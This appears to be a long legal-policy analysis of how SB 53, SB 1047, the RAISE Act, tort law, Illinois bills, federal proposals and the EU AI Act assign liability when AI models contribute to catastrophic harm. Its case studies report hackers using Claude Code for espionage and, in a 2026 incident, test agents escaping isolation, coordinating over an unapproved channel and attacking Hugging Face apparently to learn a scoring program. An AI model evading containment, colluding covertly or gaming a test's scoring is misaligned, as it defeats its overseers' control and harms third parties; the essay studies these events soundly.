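Suppose an attack on critical infrastructure would kill more than 50 people if it succeeded. An attacker succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts with common hacking tools alone, 1 per cent with a model alone, 30 per cent with both, and none with neither. The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since a tool may be powerful but hard to use, while a model can provide instructions but can't carry them out without tools.

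If the two worked independently, their combined success rate would be about 3 per cent. The other 27 percentage points come from using them together, and neither the model's developer nor the toolmaker can attribute them to the other's product. A developer that tested its model alone would find a 1 per cent success rate and might call the model nearly harmless.

To apply the but-for test, take 100 attempts that use both. About 30 succeed, compared with 2 if the attackers had used only tools. The model therefore accounts for at least 28 of the 30 successes:

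(30 − 2) ÷ 30 = 93 per cent

The chance that any one successful attack would have failed without the model is at least 93 per cent. A civil court normally requires a probability above 50 per cent, so this easily meets the standard. The same calculation for the tools gives 29 of 30, or 97 per cent. The two percentages add up to far more than 100 because two causes can both be necessary to one event.

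The model also satisfies California's substantial-factor test, since its contribution is far from negligible. Under the original RAISE Act, the developer could still have argued that the attacker's conduct was unforeseeable or that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped it. Under SB 1047, the result would depend on whether operating a tool adds to the tool's ability to cause harm. SB 53 raises neither issue, and its exemption should not apply.

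If the tools improve and succeed in 25 per cent of attempts by themselves, while the rate with the model stays at 30 per cent, the model accounts for only 5 of every 30 successes, or 17 per cent. On these figures alone, the model would not count as a but-for cause of any particular attack. The Ninth Circuit used the same arithmetic when it applied California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about a drug for morning sickness. To prove causation with statistics, the families had to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. With the model's rate at 30 per cent, the model would more than double the success rate only if the tools alone succeeded in less than 15 per cent of attempts.

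Records of a particular attack can change that answer. If the logs show that the attacker had failed for weeks and succeeded only after the model found a mistake, the 17 per cent average doesn't describe that attack well. A hosted model usually leaves such records on the developer's servers, but an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer may leave none, in which case the statistics may be the only evidence.

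The weak case also shows why planning and blame need different thresholds. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and each success kills 60 people. They would succeed 2.5 times a year on average with the tools alone, and 3 times with the tools and the model. The model therefore adds half a successful attack a year, or about 30 deaths. It probably made no difference in any one attack, but it almost certainly led to many more deaths over several years. SB 53 mainly requires developers to plan for risk, so it would be perverse to excuse a developer from planning because nobody could later prove which attack was its model's fault. A court should therefore treat a large enough increase in risk as a material contribution when it reviews a framework.

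### Two models when either would be enough

Suppose an attacker gives the same task to two models from different companies. Each model works out the complete attack and carries it out at the same moment, and either attack alone would have killed the same 60 people. Neither model passes the but-for test, because the other would have caused the deaths anyway, but nobody would have died if neither model had acted.

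If SB 53's exemption followed that test, each developer could point to the other's model as the "other software", and both would be exempt. The two companies would be better off than if only one had built a dangerous model. California's substantial-factor test avoids this result by treating both models as causes, as it does with the two fires. SB 53 probably treats them the same way, because two models that each did enough to kill 60 people have both contributed to the deaths in any ordinary sense.

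This example would have been harder to resolve under SB 1047. The bill expressly included other models in "other software", and neither model here contributed to the other's ability, so the exclusion, read literally, covered both. The attorney general could have replied that the exclusion did not apply because two models acting side by side are not "combined".

The original RAISE Act would have created another problem if a human attacker had used instructions from both models. Each company could have argued that better safeguards on its own model would not have prevented the deaths, because the attacker also had the other model. Whether that argument worked would have depended on whether the act required the attacker's conduct or the deaths to have been preventable. The act's grammar suggests the conduct, and each company could at least have prevented the part involving its own model. If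 the deaths had to be preventable, the third condition would have reintroduced the but-for test.

| Test | Tools 2%, model 1%, both 30% | Tools 25%, both 30% | Two models, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Met: at least 93% of successes | Not met on statistics alone: 17% | Neither model meets it |
| California's substantial factor | Met | Probably not met without evidence about the particular attack | Both models meet it |
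| SB 1047: contribution to the other software's ability | Met if operating a tool adds to its ability | Doubtful | Not met on a literal reading |
| Original RAISE Act, if a person inflicts the harm | Met if the misuse was foreseeable and preventable | Doubtful | Both are substantial factors, but preventability is disputable |
| SB 53: material contribution | Met | Probably met for planning, uncertain after an attack | Probably met by both |

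The result changes if the attacker has access to two models but uses only one, because the unused model contributed nothing. The developer of the model that was used might argue that it made no difference, since the attacker would have switched to the other. Courts usually reject this argument and look at what actually produced the harm. The argument has more force in planning, where it resembles the dispute over whether another company's model can serve as the baseline for marginal risk. Even then, SB 53's exemption refers to software that acts "in combination" with the model, not to software that might have replaced it.

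Investigators may also know that one of two models wrote a fatal set of instructions, but not which one. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it. California's Supreme Court held each hunter responsible unless that hunter could prove he had not fired the pellet. The rule helped an injured man suing two careless people, but it might not help an attorney general seeking a penalty under SB 53, especially if neither company was careless.

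Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can misuse models together for tasks that none would complete alone.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who broke into a small number of the targets. According to Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, people chose the targets, built the system that connected Claude to other programs, and approved the important steps. The other programs were mostly common security tools that anyone could get. Claude ran the tools, interpreted the results and decided what to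 try next.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. A contributor's share of the work doesn't show whether the harm would have happened without them, since even someone who does most of the work may be easy to replace. The estimate also comes from the company that built the model, and Anthropic could see the group's activity in Claude much better than its work elsewhere. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for outsiders to check its account.

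Whether Claude was a but-for cause of the intrusions is uncertain. State-sponsored hackers were breaking into similar organisations long before language models existed, and this group might have reached some of its targets by hand or with another model. But the group could hardly have attacked so many so quickly with the same staff, because Claude worked faster than people could. The result of the but-for test may therefore be different for one stolen file than for the campaign as a whole. According to the report, Claude was also less useful because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work.

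The substantial-factor test is easier to apply. If Anthropic's account is roughly right, Claude's contribution was far from negligible, even though the hackers used common tools. SB 1047's test gives a less certain result. Claude did not improve the tools, but the hackers' connecting system depended on Claude for most of what it could do, so Claude contributed to that software's ability.

Under the original RAISE Act, Anthropic would have had trouble calling the misuse unforeseeable, because it had reported in August 2025 that another criminal had used Claude Code for large-scale extortion. It is harder to judge whether reasonable safeguards could have prevented the campaign. The hackers gave the model a false purpose for their requests. After discovering the campaign, Anthropic closed their accounts and improved its detection methods, but that improvement does not prove that its earlier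 safeguards were unreasonable.

The component parts doctrine is a poor defence here. The hackers assembled the final system without Anthropic's help, but Anthropic had already built the software in Claude Code that lets the model act on a computer. A victim would still have to show that the product was defective, which is difficult when criminals have deceived it.

SB 53's combined-software exemption would not have excluded this campaign, but other parts of the definition probably would have. Nobody is known to have died or suffered serious injury, and nobody has shown property damage above $1 billion. The cyberattack item also covers only attacks without "meaningful human oversight", which the people who approved each major step may have provided. In any case, the campaign took place before SB 53 came into force.

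### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved much less human direction. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traced it to the company's own agents, which it was running in a test of hacking ability. METR, which published a separate investigation in August, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

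Agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so those models contributed materially on any plausible reading, and the exemption would not apply. Other software also played a part. The barriers around the agents failed to contain them, the unapproved channel let them coordinate, and the scoring program gave the attack its apparent purpose. OpenAI could argue that the attack would not have happened if the barriers had held. That is probably true, and it makes the barriers' failure a but-for cause, but it does not remove the models' own contribution.

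Looking at each agent separately would produce the opposite result. If one of the 700 agents had been switched off, the other 699 would probably have succeeded without it, so no single agent was a but-for cause. SB 53 rules out this argument because its "frontier model" is the trained system, not each running copy. Without the models the agents ran on, there would have been no swarm. Even if the agents used several models, OpenAI had made all of them, and it could hardly claim the exemption by treating one of its models as "other software" combined with another.

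OpenAI also differs from a component supplier because it trained the models, set the task and ran the test, so it both made the parts and designed the finished product. The case would have been harder if a customer had bought access to the models, built its own swarm and failed to contain it. SB 53's exemption still would not apply, because the models would have contributed materially to the attack. But in a lawsuit, OpenAI could argue that its component was sound and the customer's design was defective.

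The original RAISE Act's three conditions would not have applied to the attack, at least if no person directed it, because no intervening human inflicted the harm. SB 1047's exclusion would also have been a weak defence, because the swarm consisted of copies of OpenAI's models combined with other software, and its ability to attack came mainly from those models.

The attack resembles SB 53's listed incidents more closely than the espionage campaign does. It was a cyberattack that apparently ran without meaningful human oversight, and the agents arguably evaded their developer's control. But it is not known to have seriously injured anyone or caused more than $1 billion of damage, so it fell below the statute's threshold because of the scale of the harm, not because other software was involved.

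## Can victims still sue when a safety statute does not apply?

Victims can usually still sue. The exemptions narrow what a developer must plan for, publish and report, but they do not protect it from lawsuits by people its model has hurt. Those people would rely on negligence and product liability law, which has no list of covered disasters and no minimum number of deaths. A developer can still use the reasoning behind the exemptions as a defence in court, and judges have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are a product, protected speech or both. In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have removed the right to sue over some of the worst disasters.

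### Lawsuits and the safety statutes

SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that complies with the statute can still be negligent. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for a breach of the safety duties, and only protected whistleblowers can bring their own suits under the statute. Illinois's SB 315 also leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out that injured people must use existing claims such as negligence and product liability. New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act.

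The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause leaves laws of general application in place, and negligence law is a clear example of such a law. A developer might still argue that a verdict against it creates a "new substantive obligation", because the Supreme Court has sometimes treated damages awards as a form of state regulation. The exception for general laws is a good answer to that argument.

Victims can still sue over a danger that a safety statute exempts, but the exemption can make their case harder to prove. California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. Some families suing OpenAI rely on this presumption. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits that rely on California's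 crime of encouraging suicide, one of which also relies on its manslaughter law. If SB 53 exempts a danger, a developer does not break SB 53 by ignoring that danger, so victims have to prove carelessness without a presumption based on that law.

Victims may also have less evidence. A published risk assessment can show that a company knew about a danger, but the company doesn't have to write one for an exempt danger. If it ran tests anyway, the victims' lawyers can demand the results once a judge lets the case proceed.

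### What a claimant has to prove

In the earlier example, a model repeats chemical-weapon instructions from a declassified manual, and an attacker then kills 60 people. To win a negligence claim, the families must prove that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths.

In product liability, the families must show that the model is a product and that a defect in it caused the deaths. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the families show that the design caused the deaths, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The victims need not have been customers, since bystanders can sue too.

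The developer would first argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal. California law generally doesn't require people to rescue others from dangers they did not create, but it does require ordinary care from those whose conduct adds to a danger. The developer can argue that a model that only repeats the manual adds nothing to the danger.

The manual also matters to causation. In the earlier poison example, 1 in 1,000 people succeeded with library books and 5 in 1,000 succeeded with a model. About four of every five successes with the model (80 per cent) would therefore not have happened without it, which is well above the civil standard of 50 per cent. If the model had not changed the success rate, the families would have no statistical case. The court would look at the model's effect on the attacker, whereas SB 53's exemption depends on the form of a public document.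 A model that picks the one working recipe out of fifty might therefore be exempt under the statute, and a court could still find that it was a cause of the deaths.

A developer sued for failing to warn may reply that the danger was obvious. SB 3502, Senator Ventura's bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would excuse developers from warning about "open and obvious" dangers. This hardly matters for a weapon, since a warning to the attacker would not have saved anyone, and the victims' families would do better to challenge the design. A more serious problem for them is that the bill joins its three theories of liability (careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken express warranty) with "and", so a claimant would apparently have to prove all three, and a stranger killed in an attack never relied on a warranty. The drafters probably meant "or", and the bill does preserve common-law claims.

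A court would consider government involvement under the *Boyle* defence and the government's own immunity, and other software under the component parts doctrine and in the division of blame. SB 53's combined-software exemption applies fully or not at all, but a jury can divide responsibility by percentages. Suppose a jury in a California negligence case assigns 20 per cent of the fault to a model's developer and 80 per cent to a bankrupt company that built the model into a control system. The victims have lost $10 million in medical costs and earnings, and the jury values their pain and suffering at $20 million. The developer may have to pay the whole $10 million, but only 20 per cent of the $20 million, or $4 million. The victims would then collect $14 million of the $30 million. Juries can also assign a share of the fault to a criminal, who is even less likely to pay.

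### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame others.

Suppose a company's model is managing a warehouse and disables the fire alarms without being instructed to, and workers die. Under AB 316, the company can't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, and in many cases the two arguments will rest on the same evidence, so a judge will have to separate them. AB 316 probably matters most against the claim that a model is like an independent person whose choices break the chain of responsibility. It helps less when the dispute is over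 what the company should have predicted.

AB 316 has no exemption for public information, federal activity or combined software. It also creates no new right to sue, so victims still need a claim under other law.

### Product or speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the usual starting point for claims against chatbot companies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented personalities. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, written for insurers, lists the lack of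 age checks and of a way to report problems among the alleged design defects.

The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Futurism reported that she thought the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The defendants could have tried again later, but the parties settled before the court heard the evidence.

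Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read it as holding that the app was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The court treated the app as a product, but only on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

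The largest group of later cases is in San Francisco, where the Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in early 2026. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the judge agreed, the product liability claims could fail, leaving the families with negligence claims. The eight cases that The Volokh Conspiracy describes involve five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. More suits have followed, and IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported three in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In a father's suit over his son's suicide, Google similarly argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

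Most of these claimants are users or their families. A disaster would mostly harm people who weren't using the AI, so the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, are a closer comparison. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside her estate's suit in state court. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product or what OpenAI owed to Adams, who may never have used it.

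Claimants have had more success against social media companies. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes her finding that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". Meta expects to win on appeal.

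That reasoning would be hard to use after a chemical attack, because a weapon recipe is dangerous only for its content, while endless scrolling can hurt a child whatever the videos show. The families would have to find a defect separate from the words, such as the model's failure to stop after a user announced that he wanted to kill people. If the model had only quoted a manual to a user who gave no sign of his purpose, the claim would resemble one against a publisher, and courts have rejected most of those. The distinction in *Garcia* therefore gives developers some of the protection of SB 53's public-information exemption, but it depends on what kind of mistake the developer made, not on whether the recipe is in print.

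AEI's writer thinks that the First Amendment does protect chatbot output. If he is right, most negligence claims would fail too, unless the output met the strict test for incitement. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. FIRE warns that broad liability would make companies withhold useful answers about health or household chemicals. It accepts that a model acting as an agent may raise different issues from one that supplies information. It would be a stretch to call an agent's break-in to a hospital's network an expression of ideas.

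Defamation suits take another route. They accept that the output is a statement and seek damages because it is false. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the commentator Robby Starbuck proceed against Google, whose AI had allegedly invented sexual assaults and criminal convictions. Google does not claim that the statements were true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that a Delaware claimant at this stage need only allege conceivable facts, a standard easier to meet than the federal one. The case offers little to victims of an attack, because defamation requires a false statement and a recipe is dangerous when it is accurate.

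### Public facts and a mass shooting

Several suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University come closest to testing the public-information argument in court. The claimants say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

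OpenAI's defence is broader than SB 53's exemption because a fact can be accurate without being public. Advice built from accurate facts can also fit one person's plan in a way that no published source does. In May, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentioned a suit by the family of a school-shooting victim, which alleges that ChatGPT explained how to use a gun and when an attack would cause the most casualties. Any gun manual explains how to use a gun, but advice on when to attack, if ChatGPT gave it, is much closer to planning the crime.

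In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Florida claimants' amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling would be more useful than *Garcia* for predicting what would happen after a larger attack, because the Florida victims were third parties and a criminal, not the chatbot, directly harmed them.

States can sue as well. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack fell far below SB 53's thresholds for death and damage. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian report that draws on the news agency AFP, the 31-page complaint accuses the company of inadequate safety procedures, of knowingly testing a dangerous product without supervision and of misleading the public. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for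 a problem that all the major laboratories face.

### The Illinois liability shield

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would have worked in the opposite direction from a safety statute. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill's formal title, a developer could not be held liable for "critical harms" if it met two conditions:

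- it did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly;
- it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

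The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to summarise seven topics, including testing procedures and cybersecurity, but the developer set its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the bill did not require it to follow the protocol after release. The developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. Because the bill shielded developers only when at least 100 people were killed or seriously injured, families could sue if a developer's carelessness helped an attacker kill 99 people and seriously injure nobody else, but not if the attacker killed 100.

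SB 53 and SB 3444 both define a kind of disaster, but SB 53 uses the definition to impose a duty on the developer, while SB 3444 used it to protect the developer from suit. Excluding public information from "critical harm" in SB 3444 would therefore have left the developer open to suit, whereas an exclusion in SB 53 narrows the developer's duty. SB 3444 contained no exclusion for public information, government activity or combined software, so its protection covered all three.

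Suppose 120 people die in a chemical attack, and the developer of the AI model the attacker used was careless but not reckless and had published its documents. SB 3444 would have protected the developer even if the model had only repeated a library book. If the bill had included SB 53's exemption, the victims' families could have defeated that protection by finding the book. To keep it, the developer would have had to argue that its model's help was original, the opposite of what it would argue under SB 53. But the same book would also have helped the developer argue that its model made no difference.

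An exclusion for federal activity would have left military suppliers open to lawsuits, though they could still have used the *Boyle* defence. An exclusion for software combinations to which the model did not materially contribute would have changed very little, because a claimant who can't show that the model contributed loses anyway.

OpenAI testified for the bill in April. A spokesperson told Wired that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (repeated in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault usually doesn't matter when a company engages in a highly dangerous activity, so a shield for everything short of recklessness set the bar very low. She was referring to strict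 liability, which courts apply to work such as blasting. It is uncertain whether they would apply it to AI, partly because the rule seldom covers activities in common use.

*It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 per cent of Illinois residents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His group supports stricter laws, and the poll question, as he described it, left out the conditions on the exemption, so the figure probably overstates opposition to the actual bill.

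In May OpenAI changed its position, and its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield. She said it had backed the rest of the bill and had been silent on that provision. Transformer, which published the testimony, noted that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI's explanation is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the bill's main legal effect and publishing the documents was only the way to qualify for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead.

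The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) showed no further action in July. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, unless legislators revive it first. Another Illinois bill, HB 5044, would do the opposite by declaring chatbots to be products and making their providers strictly liable. EPIC (2026), the privacy group that wrote the model for HB 5044, testified for the bill in May.

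### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the most direct federal answer to the product-or-speech dispute. It would define AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken warranties. It has no equivalent of SB 53's exemptions, but the fact that information was public could still help show that a danger was obvious or cast doubt on causation. The bill addresses many combinations of products by allowing a company that deploys somebody else's system to be held liable as a developer if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system.

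On 7 October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It is unclear how the House draft treats the three exemptions. The draft's chances improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though President Trump could veto it.

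Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. No text was public in mid-September. For victims, the most important questions are whether they could sue for a breach of the duty or only the government could enforce it, and how far the bill would displace state law. A broad clause displacing state law could end state negligence claims without giving victims a federal claim to replace them.

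Anthropic has offered US lawmakers a draft AI safety bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a report by Politico. The bill would let a federal judge stop a model at the Commerce Department's request if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The covered sources of risk are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. The bill would override some state laws, including California's. The CNA article doesn't mention private lawsuits or any of the three exemptions.

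| Proposal | Who could act against a developer | Public information | Federal activity | Combined software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Victims, states and the US Attorney General | No exemption; may support a defence | No exemption; existing defences may apply | No exemption; some deployers liable as developers |
| House draft of 7 October | Victims | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The federal government; victims' role unclear | No public text in mid-September | No public text in mid-September | No public text in mid-September |
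| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Not mentioned in the report | Not mentioned in the report | Not mentioned in the report |
| FRONTIER Act, for comparison | Federal officials; general laws survive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

If one of these bills displaced state lawsuits over "catastrophic risks" and borrowed California's definition of the term, the exemptions would again help victims, because state law would still cover whatever the federal definition left out.

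### Damages that a company cannot pay

A right to sue is worth little if the defendant has no money. In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell described the effect on safety as the judgment-proof problem. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than that.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a $300 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it would skip the precaution if it cared only about its own losses. If the disaster happened, the victims would receive 10 cents for each dollar of damage, before legal costs.

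Even the largest developers might be unable to compensate victims fully. Transformer reported in May that investors were about to value Anthropic at $900 billion, but that value depends on future profits. Much of that profit would disappear after a catastrophe, and the company could not turn all of its value into cash for victims. SB 53 also covers much smaller companies.

Insurance could help, because an insurer that covered the full $100 billion would charge far more if the company skipped the precaution. Few insurers would sell such a policy. They set prices from past claims, and a first catastrophe has none. Moody's observes that insurers are used to technologies that spread slowly while evidence of their dangers accumulates. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.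 Many policies already exclude war and nuclear harm, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks. Victims could still sue over harm that a policy excludes, but that policy would not help pay their claim.

Congress dealt with this problem once before, in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act requires nuclear reactor operators to carry private insurance and, since 1975, to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together now provide about $16 billion. In return, the law partly shields the industry by capping its liability.

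Victims of a cyberattack might be unable to recover some losses even from a solvent company. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a gas leak in Los Angeles could not sue in negligence for lost income alone, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured them. Businesses that lost customers because a cyberattack cut the power could have the same difficulty. New York law can be just as strict about product claims. In December 2025, a federal judge there dismissed a suit over gambling addiction because the claimants had no physical injury, according to Mondaq.

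Victims may also lack proof. A biological attack could leave no trace of which model the attacker used, and the government could withhold secret evidence about a military system.

### Deterrence without a list of dangers

One clear advantage of liability over SB 53 is that nobody has to list the dangers in advance. The duty of reasonable care covers any harm a developer should have foreseen. A negligence claim might therefore cover harms that SB 53 leaves out, such as an attack on a power grid by a criminal whom a model coached, injuries that build up over years, or a disaster that kills 30 people.

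Lawsuits also make it harder for a developer to be the sole judge of whether its model is dangerous. If a company's tests showed that its model doubled novices' success at planning a weapon, as in the earlier example, the company would have to hand over that result in a lawsuit. A jury could find the model dangerous whether or not the information it provided was already public.

This deterrent is weakest for the largest disasters, because of the judgment-proof problem. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" in his interview with Munis, has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. If an accident that did $1 million of damage showed that a company had run a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and a court could add damages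 on that scale. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss will seldom be constitutional, and this award would be a thousand times the loss. A legislature could instead charge developers for such risks in advance, through fees or compulsory insurance, but officials would then have to decide which dangers to count.

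## How do laws outside the United States treat the same three matters?

The European Union's AI Act and revised Product Liability Directive are together the closest foreign counterpart to the American safety statutes. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks in advance. The directive lets people claim compensation after a defective product harms them. Neither law has an exemption like California's for public information or combined software. The AI Act excludes some government use, but its exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, while SB 53's depends on who is acting.

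### Public information under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are currently models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. SB 53's threshold is ten times as high.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not mention whether the information involved is public.

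The word "specific" still gives developers a limited version of the marginal-risk argument. If a model only repeats what is in a library book, its developer can argue that the danger comes from the book and not from the model's advanced capabilities. That argument fails if the model works out why a homemade batch went wrong, because the danger then comes from those capabilities.

A developer could not escape the definition of systemic risk by pointing to a rival's equally capable model. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so ten equally dangerous models can all pose a systemic risk. The developer would have a better argument if an older, weaker model, such as a free one from two years ago, gave the same help, because the danger would arguably no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The definition could then cover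 less as older models spread, even though the public would be no safer.

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph that guides courts but does not bind them, lists risks from the same four kinds of weapon as SB 53. These risks include lower "barriers to entry" for people who want to develop or use the weapons, and a model can lower those barriers without revealing secret information. Under the AI Act, a developer has to ask whether its model makes a weapon easier to build, while SB 53 lets it ask whether the same information is available elsewhere in a similar form.

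### What the Code of Practice lets a developer discount

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

The Code appears to have no clause that excludes a danger because the information behind it is public, but it lets a developer take account of what people could do without the model. Its description of chemical and biological risk covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers, and "significantly" implies a comparison with what attackers can already do. Its list of testing methods includes uplift studies, the kind of trial that Hong and colleagues ran. A developer can therefore conclude that its model adds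 little to what attackers can find on the internet, but only after testing it.

The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also restricts how a developer can reach that conclusion. Signatories must generally use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. In the earlier example of the toxic chemical and the declassified manual, SB 53 let the company leave the danger out of its framework. A signatory of the Code could cite the manual as evidence that the added risk was small, but it would have to include that reasoning in its report to the Commission's AI Office, where an official could disagree.

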